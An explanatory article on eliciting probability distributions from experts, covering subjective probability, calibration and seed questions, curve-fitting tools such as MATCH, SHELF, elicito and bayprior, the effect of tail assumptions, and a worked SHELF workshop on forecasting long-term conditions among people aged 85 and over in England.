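# Eliciting probability distributions from experts: protocols, tools and standing as scientific evidence

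## What it means to turn an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining an expert's judgement about an unknown quantity, usually as a probability distribution, which describes the values the quantity might take and how probable each range of values is. Government agencies have used it to estimate quantities that nobody had been able to measure, such as accident risks at nuclear power plants, the effect of lead on children's IQ, future sea level rise and the chance of human error in train control.

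Expert elicitation is narrower than the judgement scientists use when they drop an outlier or choose a statistical test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) reserves the term for exercises with an unambiguous question, a formal protocol, a body of evidence that the experts receive, an interview that encodes their beliefs as probabilities, and a quantitative result. An advisory panel that comments on a draft does not qualify. In *Expert elicitation*, the Sheffield statistician Jeremy Oakley names two difficulties: helping the expert think carefully about uncertainty without too much or too little confidence, and building a whole distribution from a few simple judgements.

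### Probability as a degree of belief

Frequentists define the probability of heads as the share of heads that a very long run of coin tosses would approach. This definition doesn't cover events that happen only once. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009) gives the example of someone who thinks Jones has an 80% chance of winning the next congressional election in a district. That claim makes no sense to a strict frequentist, because there is only one such election.

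Elicitation relies on the subjective, or Bayesian, interpretation of probability, in which a probability is one person's degree of belief given what that person knows. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces this interpretation back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions from Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. The usual notation is P(X | i), the probability of event X given information i. Two experts with different information can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken, and an expert's probability should change when new data arrive.

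A degree of belief must obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.3 must give 0.7 to its not happening, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. When there are plentiful records of a stable, repeating event, the subjective probability should also come to match the frequentist one. For example, a traveller who has every past arrival time of the mid-morning bullet train from Kyoto to Tokyo would do well to use that record as a forecast.

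These laws rule out contradictions, but a person can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Goossens and Cooke write in *Expert judgement* that, from the standpoint of the theory of rational decision, one assessor's probabilities are as good as another's, and no rational mechanism exists for persuading people to adopt the same ones. Preferring one expert's distribution to another's therefore requires some further test.

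### A drive to the airport

In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Granger Morgan illustrates the procedure with a small example. Morgan is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has elicited judgements from climate scientists, forest ecologists and reactor specialists. He imagines asking a colleague, who has often driven to the airport at midday, how long the drive would take if he left now. The question assumes normal traffic, so the colleague can ignore ice storms and presidential motorcades.

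Morgan first asks the colleague for the longest time he could expect the drive to take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. Morgan then asks whether it could take longer than that in normal traffic. The colleague concedes that it could, and raises his maximum to perhaps 65. For the minimum, he reasons aloud that 30 miles at 60 miles an hour takes half an hour and that he sometimes drives a bit faster, so the answer is between 25 and 30 minutes. Morgan asks for probabilities only after the colleague has given this range. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40, which implies 0.35 for 40 minutes or less.

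The answers are points on a cumulative distribution function, the curve F(t) that gives the probability that the drive takes no longer than time t.

| Minutes, t | F(t), the probability that the drive takes no longer |
|---|---|
| 25 | about 0 |
| 40 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 0.98 |
| 65 | about 1 |

Reading the curve from probability to value gives quantiles, the values below which the quantity falls with stated probabilities. Joining the four points with straight lines puts the median (the 50% quantile) at about 45 minutes and the quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) at about 36 and 53 minutes. A credible interval is a range that the expert believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Here the 90% credible interval runs from the 5% quantile, about 27 minutes, to the 95% quantile, about 59 minutes. Straight lines are crude, and real elicitations use smoother curves.

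The colleague's first "maximum" of 45 minutes turns out to be roughly the middle of his own distribution. If Morgan had stopped at that first answer, he would have recorded a belief the colleague did not hold. The later answers need more work too, because half an hour at the usual speed is hard to reconcile with a 65% chance of more than 40 minutes. A careful interviewer would ask where the extra time goes. Morgan leaves the best estimate until last because people who start from one number tend to adjust too little from it.

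In a formal exercise, the interviewer is called the facilitator and trains the experts, asks the questions and challenges the answers. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a particular group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work. More often he knows it but distrusts the group's instruments, and his reason is recorded next to the number.

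The target question is the one the analyst wants answered, and wording it takes a surprising amount of effort. EPA recommends a clairvoyance test, in which an all-knowing being should be able to answer the question without asking for clarification. In its example, a homeowner wants to know the average concentration of lead in the soil "at my home". The clairvoyant would have to ask about the property line, the depth of soil, the paved areas and the moisture on the day. The reworded question asks for the current concentration, in milligrams per kilogram, in the top two inches of unpaved soil within the legal boundaries. Without this work, two experts can appear to disagree only because they answered different questions.

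### Why numbers and not words

If an expert says only that a long drive is "unlikely", listeners can't tell what probability the expert means. Morgan asked members of the Executive Committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agency's science, to put probabilities on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The words would describe the chance that a chemical causes cancer in people. The lowest probability that members attached to "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude. Since no probability exceeds 1, at least one member would have accepted "likely" for a probability of about one in ten thousand. The highest probability they attached to "not likely" varied by more than five orders of magnitude. One member's "likely" included some probabilities that another member called "not likely".

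Other evidence suggests that people agree more closely on what these words mean. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program also describes a review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which the average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between studies. "Likely" averaged 0.69 and "unlikely" 0.16. Mosteller and Youtz then asked science writers, whose median for "likely" was 0.71, with the middle half of their answers between about 0.63 and 0.78. Mosteller and Youtz thought a general code from words to numbers might be feasible, but several psychologists who commented on the paper replied that context shifts the meanings too much.

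Both results can be true, because averages over many people may be stable even when any two people differ widely. But someone reading an expert's report has only that one expert's words. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change addressed this problem by defining "likely" as a probability of 0.66 to 0.90 and "very likely" as 0.90 to 0.99. This works, but only because numbers now define the words. Even a fixed scale of words leaves out most of what a distribution contains, such as how extreme the worst case is.

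### Accuracy and informativeness

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each give 90% credible intervals for how long each of 100 drives will take. Anna has looked up past driving times on the road and gives the same interval every time, 20 to 90 minutes. Of the 100 drives, 91 fall inside it. Ben considers the time of day and the weather and gives a five-minute-wide interval for each drive. Only 55 drives fall inside his intervals.

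Anna has good statistical accuracy, also called calibration, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the true values turn out as stated. Ben is overconfident, a fault that researchers often find in laboratory experiments. But Anna's intervals are too wide to be much use to someone with a plane to catch. Ben's are far more informative, meaning that his distributions concentrate their probability in a narrow range. A third expert whose intervals were 15 minutes wide and contained the true time for 90 of the 100 drives would be better than either. Anna would have been underconfident if all 100 drives had fallen inside her 90% intervals, because she would have been claiming less than she knew.

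An analyst can measure informativeness as soon as the expert answers, but can judge accuracy only after learning the true values for many questions. One miss doesn't show that an expert is inaccurate, since an ideal expert's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. Ten questions don't help much, because an ideal expert's intervals would contain eight or fewer of the ten true values about one time in four by chance.

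The true answers to target questions may not be known for decades, if ever. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, therefore proposed also asking experts seed questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. His method, the Classical Model, scores each expert's answers to the seed questions for accuracy and informativeness, then uses the scores to weight the experts' answers to the target questions. It assumes that a good score on the seed questions predicts good answers to the target questions.

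### When to ask experts, and when not to

Elicitation is useful when a decision is due, the data are missing or inadequate, and someone has relevant knowledge. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol et al., 2010) describes it as one of the only options for synthesising scientific knowledge when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which EPA credits with the longest experience of elicitation among federal agencies, also considers using it when more than one model of a process fits the available data.

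Goossens and Cooke give two examples of questions that fall outside the scope of expert judgement: the speed of light, which physicists have already measured to everyone's satisfaction, and the existence of God, on which no one is an expert in the required sense. Expert judgement is suited to questions between these extremes. One is how poisonous a substance is to humans, where ethics forbids the experiment but toxicologists have measurements from other species. Another is how far a toxic plume spreads 50 kilometres from its source, where engineers can measure the spread at one kilometre. Such questions come with related measurements that seed questions can draw on.

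An expert can also know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Morgan warns that the further a question moves from natural science and well-tested models towards outcomes that depend on how people behave, the more one should ask whether predictive expertise exists at all. The method does not apply to questions of value, such as how much a government should spend to prevent one death, because they have no true answer for a clairvoyant to report or a probability distribution to describe.

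Morgan says elicitation should not be a cheap substitute for the needed science, and it is not especially cheap. Goossens and Cooke put the total effort in past studies at between one person-month and one person-year, with four to twenty experts. The American Bar Association objected in 2003 that where the underlying science is too uncertain, numbers from elicitation are guesses that risk a false sense of precision. It advised using such methods sparingly and disclosing every use.

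### How the practice began

Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice provided a theoretical basis for elicitation, and decision analysts in business and government were running formal elicitations by the early 1970s. The 1975 US reactor safety study, WASH-1400, was the first to use expert judgement extensively, because operating records lacked failure data that its nuclear risk assessment needed. In 1977 and 1978, EPA elicited probabilities for the health effects of ozone. By EPA's own account, that early work drew on little experience and had no formal protocol.

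Reviewers pushed the field towards formal procedures. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 1991) describes a large nuclear safety study whose first elicitation relied mainly on in-house experts and the project's own staff. After strong criticism from peer reviewers, the team started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. It trained them in probability judgement, interviewed them individually and documented the resulting distributions, roughly 1,000 in all. The reviewers received the second attempt much better. This shows that formal procedures and a wider choice of experts can win over critics, but not that the second set of distributions was more accurate.

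Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) proposed scoring the experts. During the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly studied uncertainty about the consequences of nuclear accidents, and Cooke and Goossens (1999) wrote a procedures guide for the European Commission. Their *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008) reviewed 17 years of applications of the Classical Model.

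A second school developed among statisticians at Sheffield, who came to elicitation through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which represents what is known before the new data. O'Hagan, Oakley and colleagues published the book *Uncertain Judgements* in 2006, and O'Hagan and Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts discuss their answers and agree on one distribution. These methods are still used. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a paper on draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists SHELF and the older Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, as ways to set priors for drug trials.

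The two schools disagree about what a good result is. In *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) hold that an elicitation succeeds when it faithfully represents the expert's opinion, and that nobody can judge it "true" in any objective sense. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) hold that "validation is the cornerstone of science", and the Delft school treats expert judgement as scientific data, subject to empirical control like any other. EPA takes a third position: an elicitation can describe the state of knowledge but adds no new data, because no one has run an experiment or made an observation. A regulator who receives a distribution for a chemical's toxicity has to know which of these it is, and what would make it evidence about the chemical as well as about the experts' beliefs.

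## How software fits a distribution to an expert's answers

An expert supplies only a few points of the distribution that a regulator receives. Morgan's colleague, for example, gave four for his drive to the airport. To fill in the rest, most elicitations use a formula such as the normal distribution, and software adjusts its parameters until the curve passes as close as possible to those points.

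In *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014) present the MATCH Uncertainty Elicitation Tool, a free website, as an easier front end to the SHELF software. MATCH is the name of a British research project on healthcare technology that needed users' opinions about medical devices. The expert works in a web browser, and a server fits the curves in R, a statistical programming language.

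### Five ways of giving the same answer

Suppose a hospital asks an engineer how many days a specialised spare part will take to arrive. She first sets a lower and an upper limit, say 0 and 100 days, which MATCH calls the range. Then she picks one of five formats. The answers in the last column below all express roughly the same belief.

| Format | What the expert does | The engineer's answers |
|---|---|---|
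| Roulette | Spreads a fixed number of chips over equal bins | 20 chips over ten 10-day bins: 1, 4, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Quartile | Sets the median and the two quartiles | 30 days; 20 and 45 days |
| Tertile | Sets the median and the two values that mark off three equally likely parts | 30 days; 23 and 39 days |
| Probability | Gives probabilities for three intervals | 38% below 25 days, 80% below 50, 6% above 75 |
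| Hybrid | Sets the median and gives probabilities for two outer intervals | 30 days; 25% below 20, 12% above 60 |

In the roulette format, the share of chips in a bin is the probability of that bin, so the engineer's four chips between 10 and 20 days give that bin a probability of 20%. In the other formats she moves sliders. To set the median, for instance, she divides a coloured bar representing the range into two parts she thinks are equally probable.

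None of the formats requires a mean, a variance, or a 5% or 95% quantile. Morris and colleagues consider means and variances difficult to judge, and they avoid the outer quantiles because people tend to be overconfident about them. Most of their users found roulette the easiest format, but the easiest format is not necessarily the most accurate. Psychologists have tested accuracy in the laboratory.

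In the roulette method, the number of chips limits how small a probability an expert can enter. During the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, used MATCH to interview 15 experts. Each expert spread 20 chips over bins for the number of cases in a health zone in the coming month, from 0–1 up to 48–50. For January 2020 the experts gave no probability to more than 20 cases in the zone of Beni, which then reported 22. They may have thought this impossible, but each chip was worth 5%, so an expert who put the chance at 2% had to either enter 5% or leave those bins empty. MATCH accepts any number of chips, so a facilitator who cares about unlikely outcomes can hand out 100.

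### From three answers to a curve

Each answer is a point on the cumulative distribution function, a value x with its probability p. A family of distributions, such as the normal, has a formula F(x; θ) for this function, where θ stands for the parameters that set its position and shape. The software searches for the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors:

S(θ) = Σ [F(xᵢ; θ) − pᵢ]²

For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the quartile format, this becomes

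[F(x₀.₂₅; a, b) − 0.25]² + [F(x₀.₅; a, b) − 0.5]² + [F(x₀.₇₅; a, b) − 0.75]².

The errors are differences in probability, not in days, so the method gives little weight to a poor fit in the tails, where a large change in days can correspond to a very small change in probability.

MATCH repeats the search for six families: normal, Student-t, beta, gamma, lognormal and log Student-t. The Student-t is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, and MATCH fixes its degrees of freedom, which control the weight of the tails, at 3. The beta stays between two limits, which MATCH takes from the range. A quantity follows a lognormal or log Student-t distribution if its logarithm follows a normal or Student-t distribution, respectively, and both families can represent delays that sometimes run very long.

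A lognormal distribution fits the engineer's quartiles of 20, 30 and 45 days exactly, because 30/20 and 45/30 both equal 1.5, which makes the logarithms evenly spaced. The mean of the logarithm is μ = ln 30 ≈ 3.40. The upper quartile of any normal distribution lies 0.6745 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 1.5 / 0.6745 ≈ 0.60.

A normal distribution can't match these answers exactly, because it is symmetric and her upper quartile is further from the median than her lower one. The closest normal by least squares has a mean of 31.4 and a standard deviation of 18.8. The log Student-t fits the answers exactly, as the lognormal does.

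| Fitted family | Fitted quartiles (days) | 5% point | 95% point | 99% point | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19, 31, 44 | 0.5 | 62 | 75 | 31 |
| Lognormal | 20, 30, 45 | 11 | 81 | 121 | 36 |
| Log Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 20, 30, 45 | 9 | 104 | 333 | infinite |

The normal is plainly wrong at the lower end, since it gives a 4.7% probability to the part arriving before the hospital orders it. The upper end is harder to judge. The wait that would be exceeded in 1% of cases is 75, 121 or 333 days, depending on the distribution. The log Student-t also can't give a usable average cost of renting a replacement, because its tail is so heavy that the average is infinite.

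### Who decides the tails

The engineer gave the same three answers throughout. The rows differ because of the choice of distribution family, which the software or the analyst made for her.

MATCH reports which family fits best, but two of the three families fit perfectly, so the choice between them depends on where the numerical search stops. The current SHELF software has a related problem. *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* (2024), Oakley's help page for the fitting function, warns that with only three answers the best-fitting family is likely to be the skew-normal, a lopsided version of the normal, simply because it has three parameters to adjust. A curve with three parameters can go through most sets of three points, so a perfect fit gives little reason to trust its tails.

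The next safeguard is feedback, in which MATCH marks any two percentiles of the fitted curve and the facilitator asks the expert whether they look right. Its value depends heavily on which percentiles the facilitator shows. All three curves put the tertiles within a day of 23 and 39, so the engineer cannot use them to tell the curves apart. If the facilitator shows the 95% points, she has to say whether the chance of waiting more than 81 days is one in twenty or closer to one in thirteen. Experts make this kind of judgement badly, which is why MATCH does not require it at the start, and the number already on the screen may influence her answer.

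An expert's median and quartiles do not determine the tails of the distribution, even when the answers are symmetric. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) gives the example of an expert whose median is 0 and whose quartiles are −0.6745 and 0.6745, the same as those of a standard normal distribution. Infinitely many other distributions share these values. The normal has its 99% point at 2.3, while a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same quartiles has it at 4.0, and a Cauchy, with still heavier tails, has it at 21.5. One remedy is to ask the expert for a quantile further into the tail, as Kadane and colleagues did in 1980 with the 90% quantile. The fitted tail then depends on the expert's own answer, though that answer may be overconfident.

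Newer families are more flexible. Thomas Keelin's metalog (2016) works backwards from probability to value. With three terms, its quantile function is

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1−p)) + a₃ (p − 0.5) ln(p/(1−p)).

The metalog's parameters enter its quantile formula linearly, so they are easy to find from a set of quantiles (Khokhlov, 2021, *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*). Three quantiles give three linear equations, which can be solved without a search. For the engineer, a₁ is 30, a₂ about 11.4 and a₃ about 9.1. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses another family, the shifted log-logistic, which can be skewed left or right and also has a closed formula for its quantiles.

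Both families reproduce the engineer's quartiles exactly, but the metalog puts her 99% point at 103 days and the shifted log-logistic puts it at 164. Their flexibility fixes the normal's poor fit in the middle of the distribution, but nobody asked her about the tails, and her quartiles don't determine them.

Flexible families are still useful when many people answer and no facilitator checks each curve. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, found that the gamma distributions used in earlier studies could not match every respondent's answers. Its analysts tried a metalog first and moved on to other flexible families when a fit failed their checks. A drawback is that two respondents with similar answers can get tails from different formulas.

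### Cutting the tails off

An analyst can also prevent long tails by choosing a family with hard limits. *Pain score distribution*, which used the SHELF method to study two elbow operations, fitted beta distributions by default because they stay within each expert's limits. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fits beta distributions to experts' estimates of probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. For other quantities it uses the PERT distribution, a beta fully defined by a minimum a, a maximum b and a most likely value m, with mean (a + 4m + b)/6. The argument for using m is that people asked for their best estimate tend to give the most likely value anyway.

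The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recently had to defend this practice after a Dutch government risk office complained in 2025 about distributions that EFSA's plant health panel had fitted when assessing the risk of pests entering the EU. The office said that some were not bounded enough and others were bounded too strictly. Baptista, Berlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment* that the experts agree on a range, a median and two quartiles. The software then fits a curve to these five points, treating the ends of the range as the 1% and 99% quantiles. The panel favours a bounded beta because experts can't judge very small probabilities well, and an unbounded curve would extend far beyond anything they had said. The Dutch office had objected that "such a sharp boundary does not seem reasonable", and the panel answered that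 the office had proposed no other way of going beyond the range.

The bounded curve gives zero probability to values that the experts described only as extremely unlikely, which would be a serious fault in a study of rare disasters. But EFSA usually reports 90% intervals, and the exact position of the curve's edge matters much less for those. The choice of curve also mattered little compared with the dispute over one of the inputs. The Dutch office's figure for the share of imported roses carrying a particular moth was 98 times lower than the panel's, because the two read the border inspection records differently.

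### Shared screens and the SHELF package

Morris and colleagues regard support for remote interviews as MATCH's most attractive feature. A Share button produces a web link, and everyone who opens it sees and can change the same display. The facilitator can interview an expert in another country by telephone or video, watch the sliders move and question the answers as they appear. Morris and colleagues recommend that only the facilitator use the controls when several experts take part.

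The server stores every input with its time. An experimental playback mode replays the session with the original pauses, accurate to a second, so that an analyst can run it alongside a sound recording. A reviewer could see, for example, whether the upper quartile changed only after the fitted curve appeared. Playback doesn't show whether the expert or the facilitator made each change.

MATCH handles one quantity and one set of answers at a time. A group can use it to agree on a single set, but to pool separate answers from several experts, the facilitator has to run it once for each expert and combine the results by hand. Some other tools of the time could pool answers. Experts in Uncertainty's *Selection of Structured Expert Judgement Software*, a list from about 2016, includes the Elicitator, from the European UncertWeb project. Experts enter a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles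 on its website in their own time, and the website produces a pooled estimate. MATCH also can't score experts on seed questions, which Cooke's program Excalibur does.

The SHELF package for R now fills most of these gaps, but not the scoring. Version 1.13.0 (Oakley, 2026), released in April 2026, fits ten families of distribution, compared with six in MATCH. The additions are the skew-normal and "mirror" versions of the gamma, lognormal and log Student-t. The mirror versions measure distance down from an upper limit, so they suit quantities with a long lower tail. Since 2021 the package has also had an option, off by default, that stops the log Student-t from being named the best fit.

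The package includes browser apps, so a facilitator needs little programming. One app fits a curve for each of several experts and calculates a linear pool, a weighted average of their distributions. According to the change log on R-universe, the 2026 version adds an app that takes a group through the whole SHELF procedure.

*Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (Oakley, 2024) describes another app, for two quantities that may rise and fall together. The expert gives the probability c that both quantities lie above their medians or both lie below. The software converts this into a correlation between two underlying normal variables, r = sin(π(c − 0.5)), so a c of 0.5 means there is no link between the quantities and a c of 0.8 gives a correlation of about 0.81.

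Users of the package still need to take care with limits. The 2024 help page tells users who want to include a judgement such as "no chance below a" to enter it as an answer with probability 0, but the code on the same page drops every answer with probability 0 or 1 before fitting. According to a comment in the code, the facilitator is expected to enforce such judgements through the limits. But an upper limit constrains only the beta and the mirror families. The engineer entered a maximum of 100 days and put no chips above 80, and her fitted lognormal still gives a 2.3% chance of a wait longer than 100 days.

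The SHELF apps are a safer choice than MATCH for a new study, because it is unclear whether anyone still maintains MATCH. According to the SHELF website, MATCH is built on an earlier version of the SHELF code. A 2025 review of actively maintained tools leaves it out, though the review covers only a selection of them. The website advises running the SHELF apps from the installed package during a workshop, because the online copies have limited hours of use.

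### Asking about outcomes

Sometimes the analyst needs a distribution for something that no expert thinks about directly, such as a coefficient in a regression model. A doctor may have no opinion about the coefficient but a good idea of how patients' scores would vary under each treatment. *elicito*, a package for the programming language Python, works from opinions of the second kind. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, set out the method as a loop. The program starts with a guess at the prior distributions of the model's parameters, which a set of numbers λ describes. It draws parameter values from these priors, simulates the outcomes that the model would produce, and calculates the same summaries that the expert gave, such as quartiles. It then measures the mismatch:

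L(λ) = Σ wₘ Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

Here t̂ₘ is one of the expert's summaries, tₘ(λ) is the simulated version, Dₘ measures the gap between them, and wₘ is the weight the analyst gives to that gap. The program adjusts λ slightly in the direction that reduces L and simulates again, repeating this hundreds of times. This is the same idea as least squares on a few quartiles, except that a simulation replaces the formula F.

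Bockting and Bürkner demonstrate the method on a model that compares three groups. Their imaginary expert gives quartiles for the outcome in each group (0.64, 1.22 and 1.89 in the first) and for the share of the variation that the model explains. The method has to determine the seven parameters of the priors from these twelve numbers. When they chose normal and half-normal families for the priors in advance, five runs from different starting points arrived at nearly the same priors.

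Bockting and Bürkner then let a neural network learn the shape of the priors. All five runs again matched the expert's answers, but the widths of the priors varied substantially from run to run. So the agreement in the first experiment had come partly from the fixed families, and the expert's answers alone were not enough to determine the priors. They suggest showing the competing priors to the expert, who can reject the implausible ones or provide more information. If several remain plausible, the analyst can pick one or average them. Running the fit several times can reveal that the answers leave the priors undetermined, which a single fitted curve would not show.

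### Typing, sampling and drawing

MATCH avoids asking experts for means, but *bayprior* (2026), an R package for setting priors in a form that regulators can review, accepts a mean and a standard deviation and calculates the distribution directly. For a response rate with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, it gives a beta distribution with parameters 7.61 and 14.14 and a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.56. The calculation is exact, but the method relies on the expert being able to judge a standard deviation. The package also accepts quantiles, which can express lopsided beliefs that a mean and a standard deviation can't.

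*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) uses sample values from the expert instead of summaries, and the software fits a distribution to those values. The engineer, for example, would list several waits that she finds typical. The method is meant for an automated tool that takes over part of the facilitator's role.

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public predict world events, users shape the curve themselves by dragging its centre and spread. They see the entire distribution, including the tails, as they adjust it. But nobody asks them why a tail ends where it does, and they can only make curves from the shapes the platform offers.

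| Tool | What the expert supplies | What the software fits |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Chips, quantiles or probabilities for one quantity | Six families, by least squares |
| SHELF package | The same, from one or several experts, and links between quantities | Ten families, by least squares, and a linear pool |
| *bayprior* | A mean and standard deviation, or quantiles | Six families, including the exponential and Weibull |
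| *elicito* | Summaries of outcomes or of model parameters | Priors that reproduce the summaries in simulation |
| Sample-based method | Sample values | A distribution, by least squares |
| Forecasting platforms | A curve that the user adjusts on screen | The curve itself, within the available shapes |

With any tool, an analyst can easily check whether the tails matter by refitting the same answers with two or three families that match them equally well and rerunning the decision with each. If the hospital would rent a replacement part under both the lognormal and the log Student-t, the choice between them doesn't matter. If the decision changes, the analyst needs to ask the engineer another question about long delays. Publishing her three answers next to the fitted curve lets other people repeat the check.

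## How a structured elicitation with several experts is run

Unlike the hospital, which had one engineer to ask about its spare part, a government department usually consults several experts, who usually disagree. It has to decide whether they may talk to each other before answering, and how to combine their answers into one distribution. SHELF sets out a way to do this at a meeting. The package consists of the fitting software, forms, slides and advice for the facilitator.

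Anthony O'Hagan facilitated an elicitation meeting with several experts in July 2014 and describes it step by step in his article *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. The Department of Health had commissioned a project called Horizon 2035 to help plan England's health workforce twenty years ahead. The planners needed a distribution for the number of long-term physical illnesses, such as diabetes and heart disease, that people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. Such forecasts mattered because, according to the Centre for Workforce Intelligence's *Horizon 2035 Future demand for skills*, needs associated with long-term conditions drive over 80% of the additional demand for care. O'Hagan changed some details of the session in his article to make the method clearer.

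### Experts, evidence and training

Five experts took part: a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an epidemiologist, a health policy analyst and a National Health Service officer for the allied health professions. O'Hagan recommends four to eight, because a larger group makes the discussion longer without adding much knowledge. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, arrive at a similar range from studies that average experts' answers. One odd answer can easily distort the average when there are fewer than five experts, and each expert beyond the twelfth adds very little.

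Seniority is a poor basis for choosing experts. Hanea and colleagues report no correlation between credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) say the same in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, a chapter for conservation managers. Hanea and colleagues therefore advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender. O'Hagan, whose own rules concern how people behave in a meeting, avoids inviting anyone who would defer to another participant. He suggests leaving a very senior expert with fixed opinions out of the meeting and asking instead for written judgements that the others can consider.

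Before the workshop, the client drafts an evidence dossier, a single document that sets out the most relevant data for quick reference. The experts read the draft and send in anything it lacks. They have the final version in front of them during the workshop, and the facilitator goes back to it for each quantity so that they don't rely on whatever comes most easily to mind, which is often recent work or their own.

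The group spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and the dossier, and didn't start on the over-85s until 14:15. Later protocols have kept this preparation even where they drop other parts of SHELF. NICE DSU's *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes*, which adapts SHELF to forecasting how long patients will live, includes a dossier, training and a practice exercise, but the experts are questioned individually.

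### Defining the quantity

Everyone has to agree on the definition of a quantity before giving a number for it. The planners wanted the number of long-term conditions among the over-85s, N, but O'Hagan did not ask for it directly. He broke it into three parts:

N = r × (1 + X/100) × P

Here r is the 2012 rate of long-term conditions per thousand people in this age group, P is the size of the age group in 2035, in thousands, and X is the percentage change in the rate from 2012 to 2035. Good data existed for r, and population projections supplied P, both with well-understood uncertainty. The experts had to judge only X, assuming "business as now". To get the distribution of N, an analyst can repeatedly draw r, X and P at random from their distributions and calculate N each time.

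The project team's conference paper, *Horizon 2035*, describes the quantity differently. Cave, Lyscom and colleagues say the workshops considered the percentage change in workforce effort that physical long-term conditions would cause, beyond the effect of population growth and ageing. A 10% rise in illness need not mean a 10% rise in effort, because a better drug might halve the time a nurse spends on each patient. O'Hagan's edits may explain the difference, or the team may have been using shorthand. Either way, a reader of both papers can't tell exactly what the experts judged, a doubt the definition step is supposed to prevent.

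### Private answers first

The experts then write down their judgements without showing them to each other. Each begins with a plausible range, a lower bound L and an upper bound U chosen so that the expert would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. O'Hagan tests a range by asking the expert to imagine a report that X has turned out to be just above U. If the expert thinks the report must be wrong, U is high enough. Otherwise, the expert should raise U. The facilitator next shares the lowest L and the highest U in the group, the only numbers revealed at this stage, and asks everyone to reconsider whether their own range is wide enough.

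Like Morgan, O'Hagan starts with the extremes, which should counter overconfidence. He also argues that L and U pull the expert's median in opposite directions, so their effects roughly cancel. That argument is less convincing for a lopsided quantity. The midpoint of the engineer's range of 0 to 100 days is 50, well above her median of 30.

Each expert then gives a median and two quartiles. Few experts have made such judgements before, so the wording of the questions matters. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), advice from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), suggests using a bet to set the lower quartile. The expert should be equally happy to stake £10 on the true value falling below the quartile or between it and the median.

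For the median, however, Dstl recommends asking for the most likely value, to avoid confusing the expert. But under the lognormal curve fitted to the engineer's answers, the most likely delay is about 21 days, while the median is 30. If she answered Dstl's question, she would record a median about nine days too low and then place her lower quartile below that.

O'Hagan avoids this mistake by asking for a value that X is equally likely to lie above or below. At this stage he also prefers quartiles or tertiles to the roulette method. Roulette is easier, but experts tend to spread their chips too evenly over the bins, and some place them to make a nice shape.

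### The rational impartial observer

The experts saw each other's answers only after this, with a curve fitted to each expert's answers. The answers varied widely. How well the curves fit hardly matters, because they serve only to start the discussion.

During the discussion, experts explain their judgements, citing evidence from the dossier where they can. The facilitator draws out the quieter members, cuts short the talkative ones and stops people from repeating themselves. The facilitator must also remember that an argument is no stronger just because two people make it. Some discussions last for hours, but this one ended fairly quickly.

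It is unclear how much the facilitator's skill matters. O'Hagan considers it as important as the experts' knowledge, but according to the SHELF website, an untrained person who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. Hanea and colleagues expect experienced facilitators to handle groups better, but know of no study that has measured the effect in this setting.

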